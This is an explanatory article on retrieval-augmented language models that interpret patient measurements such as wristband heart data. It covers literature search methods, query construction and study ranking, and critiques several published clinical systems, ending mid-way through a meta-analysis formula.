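# Grounding Language Models' Clinical Interpretation in Retrieved Literature: Searching, Ranking Studies, and the Risks

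## How a language model interprets patient measurements with the help of retrieved studies

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions in fluent prose. Some medical systems use an LLM to interpret one patient's measurements, such as a recording of their walking, a brain scan or a night of wristband data. The system first searches the medical literature for studies relevant to the measurements. The LLM then uses both the measurements and the studies to write a short interpretation with references, somewhat like a specialist's letter.

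Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the general method of searching for relevant documents and putting them into a language model's prompt, the text it receives as input, before it answers. The collection of documents that the system can search, called its corpus, need not consist of research papers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which 90 searched biomedical papers, 68 searched clinical guidelines and 34 searched patients' health records.

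### Why the system searches at all

An LLM's built-in knowledge stops growing when its training ends, while medical research continues. PubMed, the main free index of biomedical research, gained about 1.57 million records in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics*. A model working from memory also produces statements with no basis in fact, sometimes citing papers that don't exist, and readers cannot see where even its correct statements came from. Yang and colleagues list these three problems among the reasons for adding retrieval, and note that an unaided model has no access to a hospital's own guidelines or a patient's data.

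*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and its name. The researchers joined a text-writing model to an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words, which served as a second memory that people could read and edit. To test whether they could update this memory, they listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each post. With the 2016 index it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index 68% of the 2018 leaders. When index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The researchers swapped the index without retraining the model. This makes the method attractive for medicine, because a maintainer can add last month's trial to a corpus far more easily than to a neural network.

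In the same work, on one set of questions, the system still answered 11.8% correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, so the model was also drawing on its own memory. This helps in a quiz, but in a medical interpretation with references, it means that a sentence may not be based on the study cited beside it. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for whether what the model wrote follows from the documents it was given, regardless of whether it is true.

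### An invented patient

The example throughout is an invented 58-year-old patient who wears a wristband that tracks his pulse. His resting heart rate is 74 beats per minute. Over the past 60 days it has averaged 62, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a daily value from the average) of 3.

The wristband also reports heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats. A common measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Software finds how much each gap between beats differs from the one before, squares those differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Gaps of 800, 830 and 790 ms differ by 30 and 40 ms, which gives an RMSSD of about 35 ms. The patient's overnight RMSSD is 24 ms, against a 60-day mean of 41 ms and a standard deviation of 6 ms.

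Dividing each change by the standard deviation puts both on one scale:

- resting heart rate: (74 − 62) / 3 = 4 standard deviations above his mean
- overnight RMSSD: (41 − 24) / 6 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations below his mean

If his daily values followed a bell curve, a heart rate this high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 days. Real wristband data are messier, and 60 days is a short record for judging such rare events, so the figure shows little more than that the reading is very unusual for him. A doctor who saw only the number 74 would probably not be concerned, because it is well within the normal adult range. The reading stands out only against his personal baseline, meaning his usual value and its normal variation.

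### The chain from wristband to written text

For this patient, the steps run as follows.

| Step | What happens | What passes to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The wristband records his pulse and software computes summary values | Heart rate 74; RMSSD 24 ms |
| Signal finding | Software compares the values with his personal baseline | "Resting heart rate 4 SD above, overnight RMSSD 2.8 SD below, his 60-day mean" |
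| Query | A program or an LLM turns the finding into search words or a vector | "raised resting heart rate reduced heart rate variability wearable" |
| Search | A search engine scores the documents in the corpus | Some tens or hundreds of candidate passages |
| Re-ranking | A slower, more careful method reorders the candidates | The best ten or so |
| Prompt | Software joins finding, passages and instructions | One block of text |
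| Interpretation | The LLM writes, and attaches references to its statements | A short report for the patient or a clinician |

A signal finding is a statement that something in a patient's measurements differs from a reference or from that patient's past measurements. Here simple arithmetic produces it, but a brain scan might need a trained image classifier. The query is the set of words, or the vector, that goes to the search engine, and there are several ways to compose it. Each step depends on the output of the one before. If the query leaves out the fall in RMSSD, the search will probably return studies of heart rate alone, and re-ranking can't add studies that the search didn't return.

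### Searching the literature

Many systems search PubMed or a copy of it. The US National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, which held 36.6 million records at the end of the 2023 fiscal year. To help searchers find articles that use different wording, the library maintains the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a controlled vocabulary of topics. According to the library's *Preface* to the vocabulary, the headings form a hierarchy, so a search on a broad topic also finds articles under narrower ones, and PubMed maps many everyday terms to the official heading. For example, a search for "cancer" also finds articles under "Neoplasms".

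Only the MEDLINE part of PubMed carries MeSH headings, according to the National Library of Medicine's training text *Module 1*, and by the library's counts about 15% of PubMed records lack them. The vocabulary also changes every year. In January 2026 the NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) warned that the library's automatic indexing program would keep assigning some 2025 terms to new articles for two to three months. A system that relies on headings alone will miss some of the newest work.

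Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25 ("Best Matching 25"), gives more weight to rare words such as "RMSSD" than to common ones such as "patient". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the last, and a correction for length keeps long documents from ranking higher just because they contain more words (Kiester and Turp, 2022, *Artificial intelligence behind the scenes*). BM25 works well for exact names of drugs and genes, but it misses relevant papers that use different words from the query. For example, a paper on "vagal tone" may discuss exactly what the patient's RMSSD reflects but share no terms with the query.

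Vector search tries to match texts by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system computes the vectors of all documents in advance, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. MedCPT, a widely used biomedical embedding model, was trained on 255 million clicks in PubMed's search logs, according to *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical retrieval. In effect, it learned which articles people opened after which searches. The weakness of vector search is that two studies can be close in meaning but concern very different patients.

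Hybrid search runs both and merges the lists. Since the two methods score on different scales, a common solution ignores the scores and uses only the positions. Reciprocal rank fusion, in the form that *Self-MedRAG* (2026) uses for medical questions, gives each passage *d* the score

score(*d*) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of *d* in each list)

A passage ranked first in the keyword list and twentieth in the vector list scores 1/61 + 1/80 ≈ 0.029. A passage ranked third in both scores 2/63 ≈ 0.032 and places higher, because the formula favors passages that both methods rank well.

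In the review by Yang and colleagues, 84% of the studies that reported a search method used vector search alone, 5% used keyword search alone and 11% combined the two. The popularity of vector search is weak evidence of its quality. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, note that it often needs tuning before it is as robust as BM25, a keyword method. They recall that a basic system with a 1960s design won the first round of a 2020 contest in searching coronavirus papers. By the third round, when data for tuning existed, modern methods were clearly ahead. A team without tuning data for its own kind of signal finding is closer to the first-round situation.

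### Re-ranking, and the ladder of study designs

Search has to be fast because it covers millions of documents. A second step, re-ranking, can be slower because it only reorders the retrieved documents before the language model reads them. In one pipeline from *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), vector search first returns 30 passages. A second model then examines each passage separately alongside the query, and the system keeps the best ten.

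PubMed also ranks results in two stages. BM25 produces a first ranking, then a machine-learning model reorders the top 500 results using signals such as an article's publication year, its type and how often people have opened it (Fiorini, Canese and colleagues, 2018, *Best Match*). In a live test, 39% of searches led to a click on the first page of results, compared with 32% when PubMed sorted by date. But the model learned from clicks, and a click shows only that a title looked promising. Kiester and Turp object that matching the searcher's words is not the same as clinical relevance. They think a recent systematic review that disproves an older trial should rank above it, even if the trial contains the exact phrase.

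The example uses a ranking of study designs that doctors learn early. A study's evidence level is the grade it gets for its design. Systematic reviews, in which researchers collect and appraise all the studies they can find on one question, rank highest. Next are randomised controlled trials, which assign people to treatments by chance so that the groups are otherwise alike. A cohort study follows people over time without intervening. A case-control study compares the pasts of people who already have a condition and people who do not. Case reports, which describe one patient or a handful, rank near the bottom.

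The ladder of study designs works best for questions about treatment. Researchers can't randomly assign a man a resting heart rate of 74, so the best evidence on what the invented patient's finding predicts will probably come from cohort studies or reviews of them. PubMed labels its records by publication type in a form that programs can read, so a first sort by design is easy. Combining design, soundness of method and similarity to the patient into a single ranking is much harder.

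### From prompt to interpretation

The last steps are technically the simplest. Software combines the signal finding, the chosen passages and a set of instructions in one prompt. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), for instance, uses a fixed template that puts the passages before the question. The instructions may require the system to give a reference for every claim, or to abstain (decline to answer) when the evidence is missing or too weak. For the invented patient, a careful interpretation would report both departures from his baseline and describe what the cited studies found in comparable people. It would also name possible causes that a wristband cannot tell apart, such as an infection, alcohol, poor sleep or a change of medicine.

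The model can still go beyond the retrieved passages. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 health care studies, cautions that retrieval does not by itself ensure relevant evidence, faithful claims or correct citations, and poorly chosen passages can make an answer worse than having no passages at all.

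### Grounding in the literature and grounding in the record

An interpretation can be wrong about medicine or about the patient. Retrieved studies ground it in what researchers know about similar findings, while the patient's record grounds it in facts about him, such as his diagnoses, his medicines and last month's blood test. Suppose the invented patient's record contained a note that he had just stopped taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. A system that searched only PubMed could cite excellent cohort studies on rising heart rates and miss the most likely explanation. A system that found the note could still cite a study that doesn't apply to him, such as one of young athletes.

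Research has concentrated on searching the literature rather than patient records. Only 21 of the 157 studies in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* searched a corpus that its builders described as related to health records. Roberts and colleagues argue that missing a fact in a patient's record is more dangerous than inventing one, because it is harder to notice. A doctor who follows the link to the source can catch an invented fact, but when the search misses a fact, the text contains nothing to check. The only complete remedy is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was meant to save. All eight clinicians whom the lead author had interviewed raised invented facts as a worry, but none had given serious thought to missing ones until the interviewer asked.

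Their forecast that omissions will become the main limit on clinical AI is less certain. It depends on search continuing to improve more slowly than language models, and they concede that models accepting longer prompts will need to leave out less of the record. They also know of no large study that measures how much harm omissions do, partly because it is hard to count what a search failed to find. Literature searches have the same problem. If a search returns three studies that agree and misses a fourth that contradicts them, the interpretation will cite the three accurately but won't mention the disagreement.

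## Turning patient measurements into literature searches

To search medical papers using a wristband's numerical measurements, a system has to first describe the numbers in a sentence (the signal finding) and then turn that sentence into a text or vector query, and each step can lose information.

### From numbers to a sentence

For the invented patient, the sentence was "resting heart rate 4 SD above, overnight RMSSD 2.8 SD below, his 60-day mean", where SD is standard deviation. A program could also have written "abnormal heart rate variability", which is also true but omits most of what makes the finding specific to him.

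| Detail | In the patient's case | Effect on the search if the sentence omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 and 2.8 SD from his mean | A trivial change and a rare one lead to the same papers |
| Direction | Heart rate up, RMSSD down | Studies of the opposite change come back too |
| Timing | A sudden departure from a 60-day record | Studies of people whose variability is always low look just as relevant |
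| Body side | Irrelevant for a pulse, essential for a limp or a brain scan | Findings on the injured and the healthy leg become mixed up |
| Device | Pulse sensor in a wristband | Studies that used chest electrodes look equivalent |
| Context | Aged 58, his medicines, his illnesses | Studies of young athletes look equivalent |

It matters whether RMSSD is high or low, because the two point to different conditions. Huh, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal PPG-Based Arrhythmia Detection*, describe a high RMSSD as a hallmark of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat in which the gaps between neighboring beats differ a lot. The patient's RMSSD is low. A search for "abnormal heart rate variability" would still return papers on atrial fibrillation, and a language model writing from them could suggest a diagnosis that his low value makes less likely.

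When a trained classifier produces the finding, the sentence may describe the classifier more than the patient. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Clinical Decision Support in Gait Analysis* (Giarmatzis, Horst and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains how people walk after an ankle fracture. It used recordings of 503 people, 292 of them with a fracture, walking over force plates, which are floor sensors that measure the push of each foot along three axes. A neural network learned to tell the injured from the healthy with 91.3% accuracy. Layer-wise relevance propagation then traced each decision back through the network and scored how much each point of the recording contributed to it. The software scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and kept the stretches above 0.5 that lasted at least 5% of the gait cycle.

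Each stretch became a line of text for the language model. The line gave the leg, the force axis, the phase of the step, the peak score, the share of the phase affected, and a word for strength, from "slight" (0.5 to 0.6) to "extremely strong" (above 0.9). This word reflects how heavily the network relied on that stretch, though the paper calls it a descriptor of clinical significance. The line didn't record whether the patient pushed harder or more softly than healthy people, or by how much. "Vertical force, left leg, extremely strong" could describe a leg that the patient is sparing or one that he is overloading to protect the other. If the researchers scaled each person's scores separately, as their wording suggests, the highest score is always near 1, and even an almost normal walk will have an "extremely strong" feature.

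By contrast, the system in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) keeps the direction of change and drops most of the other information. It follows ten values from a standard blood count over time. For each value, it compares the start of the curve with the end and writes a direction word. The word gives little or no indication of the size of the change, and the comparison misses a value that rose and came back down.

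The curves in their test were also simulated. The researchers built a mathematical model of each of 103 diseases from only five blood counts per disease and used the models to generate the curves. They acknowledge that a simulated value does not always move the way it does in the real illness. When it moves the wrong way, the search starts from a sentence that describes the wrong course.

### From a sentence to a query

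Even a good sentence can make a poor query. If a program searched for the short version, "abnormal heart rate variability", it would tend to get general reviews and much-read articles, because so many papers mention heart rate variability. Many of these would be about heart failure, diabetes or sport and use data from chest electrodes. The language model could quote any of them accurately without saying anything that applies to the patient.

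A more precise query would be "raised resting heart rate and reduced overnight RMSSD compared with personal baseline in adults wearing a wristband". This suits vector search, which can match the query to a passage with different wording, such as one on wristbands and early signs of infection. PubMed's search box would probably return very little, because by default PubMed looks for papers that contain all the terms. Adding the raw numbers would not help, because a keyword engine given "74" favors papers that contain that number, whether it is a heart rate or a number of participants.

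A Boolean query, which joins terms with AND and OR, gives more control:

```
("Heart Rate"[Mesh] OR "resting heart rate"[tiab])
AND ("heart rate variability"[tiab] OR RMSSD[tiab])
AND ("Wearable Electronic Devices"[Mesh] OR wristband[tiab] OR smartwatch[tiab])
AND "Middle Aged"[Mesh]
```

The tag "Mesh" matches official subject headings, and "tiab" matches words in the title or abstract. Each OR group collects synonyms, and each AND narrows the results. This query would tend to find a manageable number of wearable-device studies that included people between 45 and 64, and a reader can check why each paper appeared. Its weakness is that the last line excludes every record without subject headings. The query also doesn't specify direction. The program could add "reduced", but researchers also write "lower", "decreased", "blunted" and "suppressed".

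The most striking fact about the patient is that his heart rate is four standard deviations above his own average, but none of the three queries makes good use of it. Papers report results for groups, and a search engine has no field for how far a person's measurement is from his own average. The system can use this fact only after the search, when it compares the studies with the patient.

Zhao, Gu and Fang (2026), in *Brain AI Scientist*, make this division explicit. Their system interprets brain scans from people with psychiatric conditions. Its instructions turn test scores into broad labels, so that an IQ between 120 and 129 becomes "high", and then sort the search terms into tiers. The diagnosis, brain network and scan type go into the first queries. Names of clinical scales and the patient's sex may come later. Exact scores, handedness and medication stay out of the query and go onto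 a checklist for comparing the patient with the papers found. Leaving out exact scores is sensible, but leaving out medication could be a mistake. If the invented patient had just stopped taking a beta-blocker, the drug's name would be the most useful search term.

Some systems convert the sentence to a standard code before searching. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) describes a system that advises doctors on which scan to order. It rewrites a clinical note in standard medical English and matches it to a code from the International Classification of Diseases, a catalog of conditions that hospitals use for their records. If the American College of Radiology's guidelines cover the condition, the system uses them. Otherwise it searches PubMed.

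The code gives the same search term however the doctor phrased the note, but it leaves out detail. The code for breast pain, 611.71, does not record which breast hurts, for how long, or the patient's age. The match can also be wrong, which would lead to a search on the wrong disease. Tziakouri and Menolascina cite research in which language models working alone picked the right code only about 46% of the time, so their own system first looks up similar code descriptions and lets the model choose among them when the match is unclear.

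### Searches that miss the finding

The gait system gives the patient's signal to the language model but does not use it to search the literature. It runs the same five queries for every patient, covering walking forces after ankle fracture, the return to bearing weight, compensatory movements, recovery of function, and force analysis of abnormal gait in general. It searches a fixed set of 24 papers on ankle fracture that the researchers chose by hand.

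To prepare the corpus, a language model split each section of each paper into six to ten short pieces of knowledge, and each piece received a confidence score between 0.55 and 0.95. The search ranks the pieces by

score = 0.6 × similarity to the query + 0.4 × confidence

A piece with a similarity of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.30 + 0.38 = 0.68. A piece with a similarity of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.55 scores 0.42 + 0.22 = 0.64, so it ranks lower even though it fits the query better. The confidence score can therefore outweigh a clear difference in relevance.

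Since the queries and the papers don't change, every patient's prompt should receive the same passages, up to 20 of them. A fixed page of notes on ankle-fracture rehabilitation would do the same job. This design is reasonable when all the patients have the same injury, but the researchers' test only compared prompts with and without background notes. It could not show whether searching from a patient's own signal helps.

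The researchers picked five patients at random, and GPT-5 wrote explanations and rehabilitation plans for them with and without the retrieved passages. Two physiotherapists, each with more than 15 years of experience, rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which were written with the passages.

| Criterion | Gain from retrieval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.10 | 0.734 |
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.172 |
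| Clarity | 0.30 | 0.269 |
| Clinical benefit | 0.60 | 0.047 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.049 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if retrieval made no difference at all. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and two of the five criteria fall just below that limit. But if retrieval had no effect and the five tests were independent, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests. This lowers the limit to 0.01, and none of the five results would be significant.

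The statistical test also treats the 20 ratings in each condition as independent, but they come from only five patients and two raters, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent ratings would. A physiotherapist who likes one plan for a patient will probably like the other plan for the same patient. It is also unclear whether there were 20 ratings per condition, because the paper describes ten evaluations per physiotherapist, which would give only ten per condition. There would be 20 only if each physiotherapist rated both of the texts that GPT-5 wrote for each patient in each condition.

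The physiotherapists may still have seen a real improvement. For a 23-year-old woman, GPT-5 alone suggested heel raises and balance drills. With the passages, it produced a week-by-week plan with a goal of less than 10% difference in peak force between her left and right legs, which a therapist can use more easily. However, none of the five criteria covered whether the 24 papers support the 10% figure, and accuracy, the closest criterion, hardly changed.

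High ratings do not require a literature search either. Without the passages, GPT-5 averaged above 4 out of 5 on every criterion. In *Long Short-Term Memory–GPT-4 Integration for Interpretable Biomedical Signal Classification*, Poreddy, Sahu and colleagues sent a classifier's results on heart and brain recordings directly to GPT-4, and physicians rated the clinical accuracy of its texts at 4.3 out of 5. The abstract gives two different figures for how well the raters agreed, 0.78 and above 0.85, so the score deserves some caution. Still, experts often like fluent text written without retrieved literature, and when such text already scores near the top of the scale, retrieval has little room to show a benefit.

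Huh and colleagues' system detects heart rhythm disorders in pulse recordings from surgical patients. A language model then writes a report from the detected rhythm, a picture of the pulse wave, guideline excerpts and statistics on similar earlier patients. The system finds those patients by converting 13 clinical variables, such as age, blood potassium and diabetes, into a vector and retrieving the nearest vectors in its database. This search uses neither the pulse signal nor the detected rhythm.

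Asking what happened to similar patients is useful, but the answer depends on who is in the database. The training data came from only 22 patients, 14 of whom were included because they had a rhythm disorder. A cardiologist had confirmed such disorders in 25, or about 1%, of the 2,379 surgical patients the researchers screened. One sample report lists atrial fibrillation as a significant outcome in 45.6% of similar cases, but that figure reflects how the researchers assembled their dataset far more than the patient's risk. They did not ask cardiologists to evaluate the reports.

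The blood-count system does search with the patient's finding, but its corpus holds only 19 descriptions of typical blood patterns for 103 diseases. The search always returns the three nearest descriptions, even if none is for the right disease. The language model receives these along with the classifier's three best guesses. In 96 test cases, the classifier's first guess was correct 91.7% of the time, but the final text mentioned the true diagnosis in only 71.9%. According to Feto and colleagues, the main fault was that the model dropped a correct guess because of a retrieved description. The texts still cited retrieved evidence in 97.9% of cases. A better search method would not have helped with diseases that the corpus doesn't cover.

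### Letting a model write the query

Query rewriting means replacing the first wording of a query with one that finds more. PubMed does a simple version when it maps everyday terms to official headings. A language model can go further and add "elevated pulse" or "nocturnal heart rate" to "raised resting heart rate". It can also add "tachycardia", which would be a mistake because the term usually means a heart rate above 100 and the patient's is 74. The results would fill with papers on a condition he does not have.

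DeepRetrieval is a language model trained by trial and error to write Boolean queries, with a reward for queries that find more of the relevant papers. Tziakouri and Menolascina use it for the PubMed step of their system. They report a recall, the share of all relevant papers that a search returns, of 65%, compared with 25% for an earlier system called LEADS. In their example, the model turns "best imaging for breast pain" into "((Breast Pain OR Mastalgia) AND (Imaging OR Mammography OR MRI OR CT))".

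The difference in recall is large, but recall doesn't measure how many irrelevant papers a search returns. A broader query can raise recall just by returning more papers, which leaves more for re-ranking to sort. The example query also contains nothing about the patient, so it would be the same for a woman of 25 and a woman of 70, for whom doctors may well choose different scans.

The language model can also draft an explanation first and search with that, which researchers call a rationale-guided query. For the invented patient, the draft might mention a fall in vagal tone, the calming influence of the vagus nerve on the heart, and so add the term that his RMSSD finding lacks. The risk is that the model writes the draft before reading any evidence, so if it guesses an infection, the search returns papers on infection.

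Follow-up queries let each round of a search correct the one before. Brain AI Scientist's instructions specify a plan of four to ten stages. The first stage uses only the core terms, and each later stage adds one or two. If too few papers remain, the system removes the narrowest terms first. For the invented patient, the search could begin with heart rate variability and wearable devices, then add RMSSD, then his age group. If a stage returned no papers, the program could trace the problem to the term just added. Zhao and colleagues do not compare this plan with a single fixed query, so it is unclear how much the extra rounds contribute.

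*EpiGraph* (2026) replaces the text query with a search through a knowledge graph for epilepsy, a network that links genes, symptoms, syndromes, treatments and outcomes using statements from research papers. Its developers drew 32,009 links from 48,166 papers and clinical reference works. To answer a question, the software finds the entities the question mentions and follows the links from there. It can go from a patient's gene variant to the disease mechanism, and from the mechanism to a drug, even if no single paper mentions all three.

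In the developers' tests, following links beat plain vector search by 7.7 to 8.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about choosing drugs from genetic findings, and by 2.6 to 7.7 points on general epilepsy questions. Following more links also helped. GPT-4o answered 58.7% of the drug questions correctly when the software followed two links and 69.0% when it followed four. These are good results for questions that already name a gene or a syndrome.

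The task closest to interpreting a measurement was summarizing an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and the gains there were mostly small. Four small language models wrote summaries with and without the graph, and the developers scored how closely the wording matched what neurologists had written, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model improved from 0.26 to 0.34 with the graph, and the other three gained between 0.01 and 0.03. The scores varied by 0.06 to 0.17 from one summary to the next, so the smaller gains mean little. The models also worked from written descriptions of the EEGs, so they did not have to put the signals into words themselves.

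### One query for each hypothesis

Brain AI Scientist ties the search most closely to the patient. It starts with resting-state functional MRI, which measures how closely the activity of different brain areas rises and falls together while a person lies still. The software compares the scan with those of healthy people and reports which large networks look abnormal. A language model then proposes specific brain regions that might be involved, and each proposal becomes a hypothesis to check.

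For every hypothesis, the system writes a query that combines the region, the network, the imaging finding and the diagnosis, and sends it to PubMed, Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A second language model reads the abstracts and classifies the hypothesis as reliable, unreliable or insufficiently supported. If the support is insufficient, the system writes a new query and searches again, up to three times. It then discards any hypothesis that still lacks support.

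Zhao and colleagues follow the case of a 10-year-old boy with autism whose scan showed reduced connectivity in the dorsal attention and frontoparietal networks. The model proposed 37 regions, of which 26 passed the check. The system used these to derive 65 possible biomarkers, which are measurable signs such as a weak connection between two regions, and found 90 different papers to support them. It later ranks the papers partly by how closely their participants resemble the patient.

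The system discarded 11 of 37 hypotheses, but the detailed tables raise doubts about whether it discarded the right ones. For the dorsal attention network, it proposed 16 regions and kept 10. The six it dropped included the intraparietal sulcus and the frontal eye fields, which neuroscientists usually regard as the core of that network. An example in the system's own instructions rates both at 9 out of 10. The ten it kept included the hippocampus and the amygdala, which the same table lists under a different network. The system also rejected the intraparietal sulcus as an explanation of the dorsal attention finding but accepted it for the frontoparietal one, and did the reverse for the amygdala.

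The check probably measures how much researchers have written about a region in autism and how easily a particular query finds that work. Autism researchers have studied the amygdala for decades. The biomarkers show a similar pattern, since one paper is used to support more than 20 of the 65.

Zhao and colleagues then compared Brain AI Scientist with GPT-3.5, a much older language model, on 17 people with autism from a public dataset. They had picked people whose scans showed an abnormality, so the system never had to recognize a normal scan. GPT-3.5 wrote reports without the literature search, once with a summary of the scan and once without. Brain AI Scientist scored highest overall, with its clearest gains in using evidence and reasoning from biomarker to treatment.

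The scores came from a language model, a text-similarity program and a keyword count, with no clinician involved. The scoring instructions state that the task is not to judge whether a treatment is correct. They also reward features that the report-writing instructions require. For example, the system has to include a follow-up plan with checks at weeks 2, 4 and 8, and the scoring gives points for follow-up plans with early and main checks. A report that followed those instructions would score well whatever its medical quality. The comparison shows that the system produces fuller and better-referenced reports than an old model working alone, but it cannot separate the benefit of the searches from the benefit of detailed instructions.

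### Searching for support and for contrary evidence

The instructions for checking a hypothesis in Brain AI Scientist sensibly tell the language model to be a harsh critic. But they define a hypothesis as reliable if the model has found a paper that "significantly overlaps" with it, and as more reliable the more such papers there are. No step has the model look for studies that contradict the hypothesis. The paper also gives a nearly identical instruction for checking whether a research idea is new. There, it makes sense to treat one overlapping paper as proof that the idea is not new, but one such paper can't settle whether a claim about a patient's brain is true.

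The query makes this worse because it contains the hypothesis. A search for "reduced heart rate variability infection" returns papers that discuss both, and most will report a connection, since researchers are more likely to publish a link than the absence of one. The search may miss a paper showing that alcohol causes the same pattern. The literature is also so large that almost any claim has some support. Suppose 20 research groups test a link that does not exist, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one group finds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 50 groups it is 92%. A rule that accepts any hypothesis with one supporting paper would let most such errors through.

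The gait system avoids this fault only because no finding enters its queries at all. A better remedy is to send queries in pairs, one for the hypothesis and one against it, and to add a search for rival causes. If the hypothesis is that the invented patient is coming down with an infection, the set might look like this:

| Purpose | Query |
|---|---|
| For | reduced heart rate variability before infection wearable |
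| Against | wearable infection detection false alarms specificity |
| Rival causes | raised overnight heart rate reduced variability alcohol OR sleep loss OR beta-blocker withdrawal |

The opposing query needs the words that researchers use when an idea fails, such as "false alarms" or "did not predict". Adding "no" or "not" to the first query would achieve little. Keyword search gives almost no weight to such common words, and vector search tends to place a sentence close to its own denial because the two share a topic. The language model should receive both sets of papers with labels, so that it can report a disagreement. Paired queries require extra searches, and in a large literature the opposing query will nearly always find something. A model that only counts papers on each side could therefore present a settled question as open, so it also has to weigh the quality of the studies.

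None of the systems above sends queries in pairs, so their results do not show whether the remedy works. The nearest equivalent is the knowledge graph in *EpiGraph*, which stores links for drugs that a patient should avoid alongside links for drugs that help, so a search that finds a drug can also return the reasons against it. *EpiGraph* reports that the graph raised a drug-safety score by about 12% on average. However, the twelve average scores behind that figure are identical to twelve text-overlap scores for a different task in the same table. One of the two columns was probably copied by mistake, so the figure is weak evidence.

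Researchers could test paired queries directly, without new patients, by giving a system like Brain AI Scientist false findings, such as a randomly chosen brain region or a connection reported as stronger when the scan showed it to be weaker. They could then count how many of these hypotheses survive the check with and without the opposing query. In the autism case, 26 of 37 hypotheses (70%) survived. If about 70% of random hypotheses also survived, the check would be adding references without removing errors. The evaluation by Zhao and colleagues has no such control.

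## Ranking retrieved studies by design and reliability

A search for the invented patient's finding could return hundreds of papers, of which the language model will read about ten. A paper can earn one of those places because it is on topic, because its methods are sound, or because the people in it resemble the patient. Three invented studies show how these reasons can conflict:

- a recent, careful systematic review of heart rate and RMSSD in young athletes who wore chest electrodes
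- a well-run cohort study of office workers aged 40 to 65 who wore smartwatches
- a study of 30 men in their late fifties who wore the patient's model of wristband, with no comparison group

All three studies are on topic. The review has the soundest methods, the small study fits the patient best, and the cohort study does fairly well on both.

Keyword and vector search scores reflect only whether a paper is on topic. Changing "we assigned participants at random" to "participants chose their group" in a 250-word abstract would make the study much weaker evidence for a treatment, but would barely change its score. A small wristband study might well rank first because its abstract mentions wristbands, resting heart rate and RMSSD together. Any preference for sound methods or similar patients has to come from a later step.

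### Scoring reliability and fit

*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines all three reasons in one procedure modelled on meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies. For each question, a similarity search over titles, abstracts and subject headings picks 15 articles from more than four million PubMed records. META-RAG then scores, filters and reorders these, and the language model reads one to four of them.

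Each article receives a reliability weight, *r*, from three sources:

1. Its publication type earns 1 to 7 points, with the most for the strongest design.
2. The newest articles gain an extra point, and the bonus shrinks in steps for older ones.
3. A language model answers three questions about the methods, which cover randomisation, blinding, missing data and other signs of bias.

The recency bonus gives a new finding a better chance against one it has overturned, although a study is no sounder for being new.

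Next comes applicability, which Sun and colleagues call extrapolation. A language model separates the patient's background from the clinical question and scores how well each article matches in population (*T*ₚ), intervention (*T*ᵢ) and outcome (*T*ₒ). The total is

*T* = α*T*ₚ + β*T*ᵢ + γ*T*ₒ

where α, β and γ set the importance of each match. The final ranking score is

*S* = *r*² × *T*

With invented values for the three studies, and *T* running from 0 to 1, the scores are as follows.

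| Study | *r* | *T* | *r*² × *T* | *r* × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of young athletes | 6 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| Cohort of office workers | 5 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| Small wristband study | 3 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

The cohort study ranks first whether or not *r* is squared, but squaring moves the review of athletes from last to second and the wristband study from second to last. With the square, a study with half the reliability needs four times the applicability to get the same score. Even a perfect match (*T* = 1) would give the wristband study only 9 points, so it could never outrank a review of people quite unlike the patient. This may be the right choice, since a small uncontrolled study can easily mislead. However, Sun and colleagues give no reason for the square and do not test the method without it.

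### Filtering out studies that disagree

Between scoring reliability and scoring fit, META-RAG removes articles that conflict with the rest. It uses formulas that Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird developed for meta-analysis. In their ordinary use, *k* studies each report an effect *y*ᵢ, such as a fall in blood pressure, with a variance *v*ᵢ that is small when the study is large and precise. Each study gets the weight *w*ᵢ = 1/*v*ᵢ, and the weighted average effect is

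θ = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The statistic *Q* adds up how far the studies lie from that average:

*Q* = Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − θ)²

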